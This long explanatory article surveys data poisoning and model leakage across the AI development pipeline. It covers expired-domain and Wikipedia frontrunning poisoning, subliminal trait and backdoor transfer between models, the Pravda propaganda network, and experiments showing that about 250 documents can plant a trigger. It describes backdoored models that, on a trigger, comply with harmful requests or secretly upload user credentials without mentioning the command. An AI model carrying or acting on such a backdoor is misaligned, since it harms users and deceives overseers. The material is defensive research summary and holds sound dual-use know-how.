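# Data poisoning and model leakage in AI development: why they go unnoticed and what secure-by-design practice can prevent

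## The stages of building a model, and where each can be attacked

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers turn such programs into chatbots, coding tools and agents that act on a computer. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will do by inspecting its weights, so they have to rely on records of what went into the model and tests of its output.

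Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Model leakage means that weights, capabilities, code or training data reach people who should not have them.

Security engineers distinguish poisoning, which breaks data's integrity by altering it without permission, from leakage, which breaks its confidentiality by disclosing it to the wrong people. A safeguard against one is usually little help against the other. Encryption keeps a dataset secret but doesn't remove any poison in it. A cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes) exposes tampering but not theft, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. This is part of the reason theft goes unnoticed.

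Secure by design means making security a requirement from a system's first design instead of adding it after release. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), extends that requirement to the system's whole life cycle. Ordinary software teams at first treated security as a final check, and flaws from early development often stayed hidden until deployment, according to *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Machine learning had a similar problem. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) cited studies in which many practitioners did not know the weaknesses specific to their own algorithms, and the current principles repeat the point.

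### From web page to finished model

Development starts with collecting more text than any staff could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, cites an older estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. Developers therefore scrape the public web, and by default they trust whoever wrote the pages. Anyone who can publish a page that the scraper visits can attack this stage. An attacker who breaks into the developer's storage could also copy the collected data, including licensed or private material.

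Software then removes duplicates and junk from the collection and sets the proportion of each source in the final mixture. At this stage the developer trusts its own rules and configuration files, which its data engineers can edit. In OpenSSF's example, an attacker would need only to change a configuration file so that it draws 70 per cent of the data from the less carefully checked of two sources, instead of half. The documents themselves are unchanged and would pass inspection, but the model learns from a worse mixture. OpenSSF expects most changes of this kind to come from insiders.

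Outsiders who know what the filters look for can also try to get past them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that open-data projects such as Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb disclose their exact sources and share their curation tools, which an attacker could use to design poisoned data that passes the filters. It is not yet known how much this helps in practice.

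Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest training stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The training program compares the model's guess at the next token in a stretch of text with the real one, then adjusts the weights to make the right guess more likely. It repeats this until the corpus or the budget runs out. At this stage, the developer is trusting the training code, the outside software libraries it uses, and the machines, which may belong to a cloud company. Someone who controls any of these could alter what the model learns without changing any documents, or copy the snapshots of the weights saved during training. Even a minor tool can be used in an attack. In another of OpenSSF's examples, a data scientist installs a tampered charting library to watch the training progress, and the library sends the training data to an attacker.

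Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to shape how it behaves. People write example answers for it to imitate, or rank its answers so that a further round of training can reward the preferred kind. Sources disagree about how far a developer can trust this data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat it as usually private, curated and safe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes organisations as typically depending on crowdsourcing or open-source contributions, which are hard to vet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, add that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply such data, though they note that the feasibility of this is less studied than that of altering the web. Both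 descriptions are probably accurate for some developers, since a large laboratory with vetted staff faces different risks at this stage from a small company that downloads a public instruction set.

Many developers skip pretraining and fine-tune a model that someone else has published, so they inherit any problems introduced before it was published. Vassilev and colleagues note that in generative AI, more than in older kinds of machine learning, separate organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application-building, so they have to trust one another at several points.

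Before release, the developer evaluates the model by running it on test questions to see whether it is capable and safe enough. At this stage the developer trusts the test set and the people and programs that score the answers. As OpenSSF describes, an attacker with write access to the test data could plant material in it so that a defective model passes.

The developer also has to store the weights, which the research organisation RAND defines as all the learnable parameters that training produces. RAND argues that their theft would give an attacker direct access to the most valuable part of a developer's work. The weights condense the data, the algorithms and the computing time into one set of files, and whoever holds those files can run the model and alter it. Researchers and the software that puts the model into service need to read the files, and anyone who can read them can copy them.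 Someone who also has write access can replace them. OpenSSF describes an insider who swaps stored weights for a slightly modified version just before a scheduled retraining, which then goes ahead as normal because the new file looks valid.

Developers usually release a model through an interface, a service that accepts a customer's text and returns the model's answer while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer trusts its customers to use the answers as agreed, and an attacker needs only an account. Some developers publish the weights instead, which lets anyone change their own copy. Where a developer feeds material from live use into the next round of training, users can also influence the first stage.

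An attacker can also target a finished model through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection does not change the weights and affects only the sessions in which the model reads that text, whereas poisoning alters the weights during training and so is present in every copy of them.

### Poisoning with and without a target

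Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. The earliest known cases, a 2006 attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms and a 2008 attack on spam filters, were of this type. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers in the 2008 case fed the filter spam messages containing long runs of words from legitimate email, until it began to reject legitimate email as well. The taxonomy classes these as attacks on availability, meaning whether people can use the system at all. They are usually visible because accuracy and other routine scores drop.

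Targeted poisoning leaves general performance intact. The attacker may want a wrong answer on a handful of chosen inputs, such as a false summary whenever a user asks about one company. Or the attacker may want a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) centres its threat model on this contrast, in which the poisoned model behaves normally on clean data but produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present.

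Hu and colleagues recently mixed poisoned documents into the pretraining text of agents that operate a computer by issuing commands. One trigger was a file path containing the name of an AI company. When a request contained such a path, the agent could issue a command to download and run an attacker-controlled script, but it handled ordinary requests normally.

Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. How successes are counted matters when comparing papers. Hu and colleagues run the agent 32 times on each prompt and, for their headline figures, count a success if any attempt produces the command. They reason that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A rate based on single attempts would be lower.

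The kind of behaviour an attacker plants doesn't determine whether it has a trigger. Souly and colleagues used as few as 250 poisoned documents to train models to produce gibberish. This sounds like general degradation, but it happened only after a trigger phrase, so a routine test without the phrase would miss it.

The file-path trigger also requires less access than backdoors were once assumed to need. In their chapter on predictive systems, such as image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over the training data and, later, over the input that sets the backdoor off. A file path appears on the victim's machine without the attacker's help, so the attacker can publish some text and do nothing further.

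### Four kinds of leakage

In weight theft, the simplest kind of model leakage, someone copies the model's weight files. The thief gets the whole model and can run it outside the owner's control, with no account for the owner to suspend.

Model extraction means reconstructing all or part of a model from its answers to queries, without accessing the developer's storage. One common method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which counts as extraction when the owner of the original model has not permitted it. The result is normally an approximation of the original, and the evidence is in the logs of a service that was working as intended.

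The third kind is recovering training data from the model. Models retain some training text closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation, and a user with the right prompts may be able to extract that text. A weaker form is membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the model was trained on medical records, confirming that a person's record was included can itself reveal private information.

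The last case is the loss of code or training material, through a break-in, a careless upload or a tampered library like the charting tool above. This material is not a working model, but a competitor can use it to learn how to build one. An attacker can use it to learn which filters to get past, so a breach of confidentiality can lead to a breach of integrity. NCSC notes more generally that reconnaissance is often the first stage of an attack, and that details about a model's architecture and training data help an adversary prepare.

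Theft of weights or code is a conventional break-in, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity. Authorized users can extract a model or recover its training data by querying it through its interface, even when the company's servers are well guarded.

### Four kinds of attacker

An outsider has no access to the developer's systems, but can try to poison a model by publishing web pages that a scraper may collect, or to make it leak by buying an account and asking questions. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who contributes at most 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, does not know the model's architecture or the format of its conversations, and cannot interfere with any later stage.

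Suppliers provide material that the developer uses to build the model, such as example answers from a contractor, a public dataset, a software library or a base model. Developers trust this material more than a random web page, and it often enters at a later stage, where there is less material overall. Readers of the paper by Souly and colleagues have to distinguish suppliers from outsiders, because its fine-tuning experiments fit a supplier and its pretraining experiments fit an outsider.

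An insider works for the developer or has taken over the account of someone who does. Depending on their permissions, insiders can edit the mixture of sources, or replace or copy the stored weights. They also know which checks exist.

The malicious trainer controls the training run itself. It may be a cloud service that trains a model for a client, or a publisher that offers a ready-made base model with something planted in it. It chooses the data, writes the code and can change the structure of the network. Vassilev and colleagues describe architectural backdoors, which depend on changes to that structure and so require access to the model's design or its training environment. The client receives the finished weights and has to trust that the trainer did the rest honestly.

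A finding about one of these four does not necessarily apply to the others. Proof that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor from every known test does not show that someone with a website can do it. Likewise, a defence that catches poisoned web pages may miss changes that a trainer makes directly to the weights. An attack that works for an outsider is more worrying, since an insider or a trainer could normally do the same thing more easily.

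The access an attack requires and the moment at which a developer could first notice it both vary by stage.

| Stage | Attack | Access the attacker needs | Earliest point at which it could be seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Web pages that degrade the model in general | Ability to publish where the scraper looks | Filtering, or evaluation when scores fall |
| Collecting data | Web pages that plant a backdoor | The same | Filtering, if the text stands out; otherwise when the trigger appears |
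| Filtering | Changed rules or source proportions | Write access to configuration files | Comparison with the approved configuration |
| Pretraining | Tampered code or library | Control of a software supplier or of the training machines | Code and library checks before the run |
| Fine-tuning | Poisoned answers or rankings | Work as a contractor or open-source contributor | Review of the examples before training |
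| Fine-tuning | Backdoor in a base model from outside | Control of that model's training or publication | Inspection on arrival, which may miss it |
| Evaluation | Altered test set | Write access to test data | Comparison with a separately held test set |
| Storing the weights | Substitution | Write access | Next check of the file's hash |
| Storing the weights | Theft | Read access and a way to move the files out | During the transfer, if someone monitors it |
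| Release | Model extraction | A customer account | While the queries arrive, in the usage logs |
| Release | Recovery of training data | A customer account | Before release, if the developer tests for it |

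## How poisoned data enters a training set

Most studies of poisoning assume that the attacker's material is already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how it would get there. The measurements date from 2022 and 2023 and cover mainly image datasets, so the exact figures are out of date. But the weaknesses come from how people publish large datasets, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had them.

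### Web crawls

Maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves, to save storage and avoid privacy and copyright problems. Developers then download the images, sometimes years later. The list stays fixed, but whoever owns an address can change what it returns. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the developer receives a different image from the one the maintainer saw when compiling the list.

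The attacker has to control some of the listed addresses. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. The researchers looked up every domain in the datasets and priced the lapsed ones that were for sale. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which lists hundreds of millions of images. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled more, especially in older datasets, where more domains had lapsed.

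| Dataset | Released | Images on lapsed domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | at least 0.01% | None |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | None |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | None |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | Added after the warning |
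| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | A looser fingerprint that an attacker can fool |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | Added after the warning |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | None |
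| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | Already published |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Already published |

Poisoning a share this small can be enough to change a model's behaviour. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of it, and trained an image model on the result. The model mislabelled the targeted image in 60 per cent of cases. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

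A developer would notice nothing odd about the download, because the address is on the list, the caption is unchanged and an image arrives. The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains to find out whether anyone still used such old lists. They served no images from these domains and logged the requests, counting more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

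An attacker who can change a page only briefly can time the edit to land just before a snapshot copies the page, which the paper calls frontrunning. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and an edit that is live when the snapshot reaches its page stays in that snapshot. The English snapshot ran twice a month and worked through the articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. Roughly a third of reversions took longer than an hour. From these two measurements, they calculated that well-timed edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English articles. In 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent.

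Those are estimates, since the researchers made no edits. They expected bans and edit rate limits to keep a real attacker well below the estimates. A developer would be unlikely to notice a successful edit, because the correction appears on the live page and the developer's copy predates it.

After the warning, maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes of their images, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Developers have a reason to leave it off, because it also rejects images that websites have harmlessly resized or re-encoded. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. The researchers proposed that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order or hold each snapshot back long enough to include editors' corrections. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper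 appeared.

Neither remedy helps much with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. Its pages have no trusted originals to compare them with and no editors to correct them. An attacker needs only a website that the crawler visits, and the developer is unlikely to notice one poisoned page among billions.

### Contractors, annotators and users

To poison fine-tuning data through a contractor, an attacker has to be the contractor, bribe one, or break into the contracting company's systems. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories, has had a break-in, but an intruder can poison files only if they can change them as well as read them.

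Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a developer's staff to read a fair part of them, which helps if the poison is an odd phrase or a plainly wrong answer. It doesn't help if every example is genuine and the bias comes from which ones were selected. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tests a technique called logit-linear selection, which uses an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers give a model a biasing instruction and measure how far it shifts the model towards each preferred answer. They then train another model, without the instruction, on the examples with the largest shift. The new model can take on the bias, although nobody wrote or edited an example to express it.

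This suggests that a contractor could bias a model just by choosing which honest rankings to submit, and that a reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong. However, no contractor took part in the experiment, and the result depended on how the researchers trained the second model. The bias did not transfer when they weakened a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

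Attackers can reach user feedback more easily, but they have less control over its effect. Some developers record which answers users approve of and train the model to produce more like them. An attacker would need accounts, probably many of them, and would have to keep approving the same kind of answer. Each rating would look like an honest opinion, but the developer might notice the campaign by looking at ratings together, for instance if a group of new accounts agreed on an unusual subject. The attacker cannot force the developer to use the ratings, and normally won't know how much weight they carry. As with contractors, researchers have measured this route much less than web datasets, so its practical importance is hard to judge.

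### Shared datasets and models

Developers also exchange datasets and models through public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can upload files. To spread poisoned data this way, an attacker must control an upload that other people trust, either by building a reputation or by taking over a reputable account. Developers see the upload's description, its download count and whatever parts of the files they choose to inspect.

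Poisoned data can also enter a training set through a dataset built from another dataset. Carlini and colleagues found that few people downloaded the largest image collections in full. Other researchers built smaller datasets from them, including LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, which consist almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. Someone who had bought domains listed in LAION-2B-en could therefore poison the training data of developers who had never looked at that collection.

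Safeguards can also go unused. FaceScrub and PubFig already published hashes, but neither had an official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The PubFig script required users to run that check separately.

A tampered shared model can pass its faults on to models built from it. It can also affect models that never use its weights if a developer uses it to generate their training data.

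### Text generated by other models

Feng and colleagues write that models now help train other models by writing examples, filtering pretraining text, ranking answers and judging outputs. To poison data this way, an attacker has to control or alter the model doing the work. Researchers call this model the teacher and the model that learns from its output the student. The developer can read everything the teacher writes and remove anything suspicious, which seems like a strong safeguard.

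In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a case in which filtering failed. They named the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026 (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue short lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

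According to Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The researchers repeated the experiment with teachers that had harmful tendencies. Students trained on those teachers' numbers encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had first removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

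The effect mainly appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher changed a GPT-4.1 student but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen. One proposed explanation, which Feng and colleagues review, is that a model's weights contain accidental links between unrelated words, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers. Training on those numbers can therefore pass the preference to a student with the same starting weights, but not to a different model, whose links differ. This fits an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), in which the transfer mostly disappeared once researchers masked the few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

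The shared-base condition has exceptions. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove any answer that refers to its preference. Models from other families can still pick up the preference from the remaining answers. However, Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of the preference in those answers, so some of this transfer may be a failure of filtering. They also found weak transfer between different base models in their own experiments.

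Researchers disagree more sharply about how robust the original effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect peaked at a particular add-on size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student, whose teacher preferred wolves, mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in its training. When the prompt differed, the rate fell to 0.9 per cent, below the 8.9 per cent of an untrained student.

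Later results contradict the strongest part of that conclusion. Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for each add-on size. The peak disappeared, and smaller add-ons transferred more. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, the smallest add-on produced a student that named the cat 87 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. The fully trained student could also acquire the preference, but it needed far more data. Because they chose the learning rate that gave the strongest effect in each case, 87 per cent is probably higher than a developer would meet by chance. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also obtained transfer without LoRA, by altering the teacher's internal activity directly instead of giving it an instruction.

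A love of owls is a simple, harmless trait, so its transfer left open whether a backdoor could also pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student model on number sequences from that teacher, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and never on those with male names. It had learned part of a trigger that no reviewer could have found in its training data.

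In that experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text itself. A supplier who delivered only text could not pass on these probabilities. In another of the researchers' tests, the student learned from ordinary text alone. A teacher skilled at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on its answers raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. The student fell short of its teacher in every experiment.

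This is still an unreliable method of attack for an outsider who posts machine-written text on the web, because most developers' models will not share a base with the attacker's. The danger is greater for a company that fine-tunes a popular open model on text from another version of the same model. It is also greater for a laboratory that uses its own older model to train the next one, if both models start from the same weights and somebody has tampered with the older one.

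### Poison Fountain, Nightshade and the Pravda network

Some people already publish material in the hope that AI developers will train on it. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026 and asks website owners to add links to pages of incorrect material, which crawlers then collect. The aim is to make models worse in general. Futurism repeats a claim that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies, but the claim comes from a single source who spoke to the technology site The Register.

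There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has damaged a model. Crawlers do fetch junk. *Feeding the Crawlers*, a presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force, reports more than 600 million bot requests for an archive of randomly generated pages. That count doesn't measure how much of the material gets through a developer's filters.

Nightshade, a tool from University of Chicago researchers that dates from 2023 and 2024, lets artists protest against the unlicensed use of their pictures. It alters an image in ways a viewer barely notices, so that an image generator trained on enough such images learns to associate a word with the wrong thing. Its developers demonstrated it on models they trained or fine-tuned themselves. A commercial generator trained on a much larger, filtered collection is harder to poison, and no one has publicly shown that Nightshade has harmed one.

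The best-documented case, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Its scale is uncertain. UTS gives 182 domains and about 155 stories a day. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted about 150 sites and more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. That would be nearly 10,000 articles a day.

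Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network's real audience may be AI systems and called the practice "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

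The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. It found 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl holds about two billion pages, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002 per cent of one crawl. Developers also filter Common Crawl before using it. The audit shows that the articles are available for training, but not that they will "almost certainly" skew future models, as it claims.

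DFRLab wanted to test whether a model had learned from the Pravda articles. It needed a large model without chatbot training, so it used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its material, so DFRLab could not run the test and tried older propaganda instead. When DFRLab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

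So propaganda can get through a major developer's filters and into its model. DFRLab showed that the model could complete an article from its first sentence, but not that it would repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about Ukraine. The model reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held almost 10,000 of the site's pages. The developer may not have trained the model on those pages, or the model may not have retained their wording. Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media, mostly failed because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive holds the pages without their text.

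There is more evidence of an effect on live answers. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add what they find to the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Heise's *Poisoning training data* reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, and that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy attributes this to training on the articles, but a chatbot can repeat a false page it has just retrieved without having trained on it. Despite its headline, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's explanation that the network had infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data".

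Lawfare gives another reason to look at search first. When a subject has few reliable pages, known as a data void, a false story copied across many sites can dominate the search results. A chatbot that summarises those results will repeat the story even if its training data was clean.

The time between a page's publication and its effect on a chatbot can help show whether the chatbot learned the content in training or found it by searching. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater in his profession. In less than 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Although the post's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching, because a day is far too short for a company to collect the page, train a new model on it and release the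 result. As DFRLab points out, a developer can block a bad source's domain in live search, but removing something a model has already learned may require retraining.

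## How few poisoned documents are enough, and how long the effect lasts

Before 2025, researchers usually measured the amount of poisoned data an attacker could add as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could write 0.1 per cent of it. Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, a larger model takes more poisoned documents to corrupt, and eventually an impractical number. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in October 2025 by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew.

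### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the standard runs, they used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for splitting a computing budget between model size and training data. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data for each combination and trained each version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

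Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study, because researchers can test it only after the model has learned to refuse such requests.

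They scored the models by the perplexity of their output, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one in ten. Sensible prose scores low and random tokens score very high. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its outputs. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text had visibly broken down.

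The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The threshold for this behaviour therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data, and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. The shares differed by a factor of more than 20, but the effect was about the same. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of the largest model's data would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

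### Why the count matters more than the share

The trigger's rarity probably explains much of this. Clean documents don't contain the phrase, so they include no examples of normal text following it, and adding more of them does little to change what the model predicts after the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

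A second set of experiments also led the researchers to a more specific hypothesis. Training programs process documents in batches and adjust the model's weights once per batch, which is called a gradient step. The team took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published snapshots from its training, and resumed training from the halfway point. This time the poisoned documents switched from English to German after the trigger. The team varied the share of poisoned documents in a batch (10, 25 or 50 per cent) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth).

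Attack success again depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen, even though the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned documents when the researchers packed them into a few batches. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, so ten poisoned documents affect ten adjustments if they are in separate batches but only one if they are together. The researchers suspect that a model must go through a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data for the attack to work, and they leave this idea for others to test. Batch placement makes little difference to someone poisoning the web, since a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus will mostly fall into separate batches.

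The amount of clean text a model had seen before the poisoned text also made little difference. The team took three Pythia snapshots, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training batches, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned text. Four of these batches were enough to produce a high attack success rate in all three.

None of this necessarily applies to poison that makes a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much poisoned text raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are fitted constants.

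They also proved that the exponent a should be 2 in a large class of smooth models. Training leaves a model's weights close to the values that minimize its error, where small changes to the weights barely increase the error. A little poison moves the weights in proportion to ε, so the error grows only with ε². Doubling the poison would then quadruple a very small harm. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. The researchers attribute this to rare examples that carry an unusual amount of information, because a training process that learns more from those examples is also more exposed to poison.

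On this account, an attacker who wants to degrade a model does have to control a meaningful share of its data. However, Halder and colleagues compared models trained on about the same number of tokens, so the count and the share rose together. Their results are consistent with a rule based on share but do not separate the two explanations as clearly as the backdoor experiments do.

### Smaller datasets and harder behaviours

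Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data in fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the trigger worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it usually refused those with a similar-looking phrase.

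GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, followed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. In a version of the German-switching test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 80 per cent whether the whole dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The researchers fitted a formula to those results: attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, if the dataset is 100 times larger, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The formula is less reliable for the absolute number of examples needed. It predicts 80 per cent success with fewer than 40, but the experiments needed more. The researchers warn that many formulas would fit their data.

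So the number of poisoned documents needed varies little with the size of the dataset, but it does vary with other factors, such as the learning rate. When the team lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. An outsider doesn't know the learning rate, so cannot work out in advance exactly how many documents to publish.

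The number of poisoned examples needed may also depend on the behaviour being implanted. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks by issuing commands. Once the system date reached 2026, the model was meant to add a second command that uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning that command in its reply. The researchers trained 161 versions, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests.

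No version with fewer than 750 poisoned examples passed that test, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their share of the data, since 750 were too few even when they made up 49 per cent of it. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost identical training error, but different random seeds, had attack success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent.

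Stealing credentials took ten times as many examples as switching to German, perhaps because it is more complicated. But the two teams also used different models, training settings and definitions of success, and the learning-rate result shows that settings alone can change the number needed severalfold.

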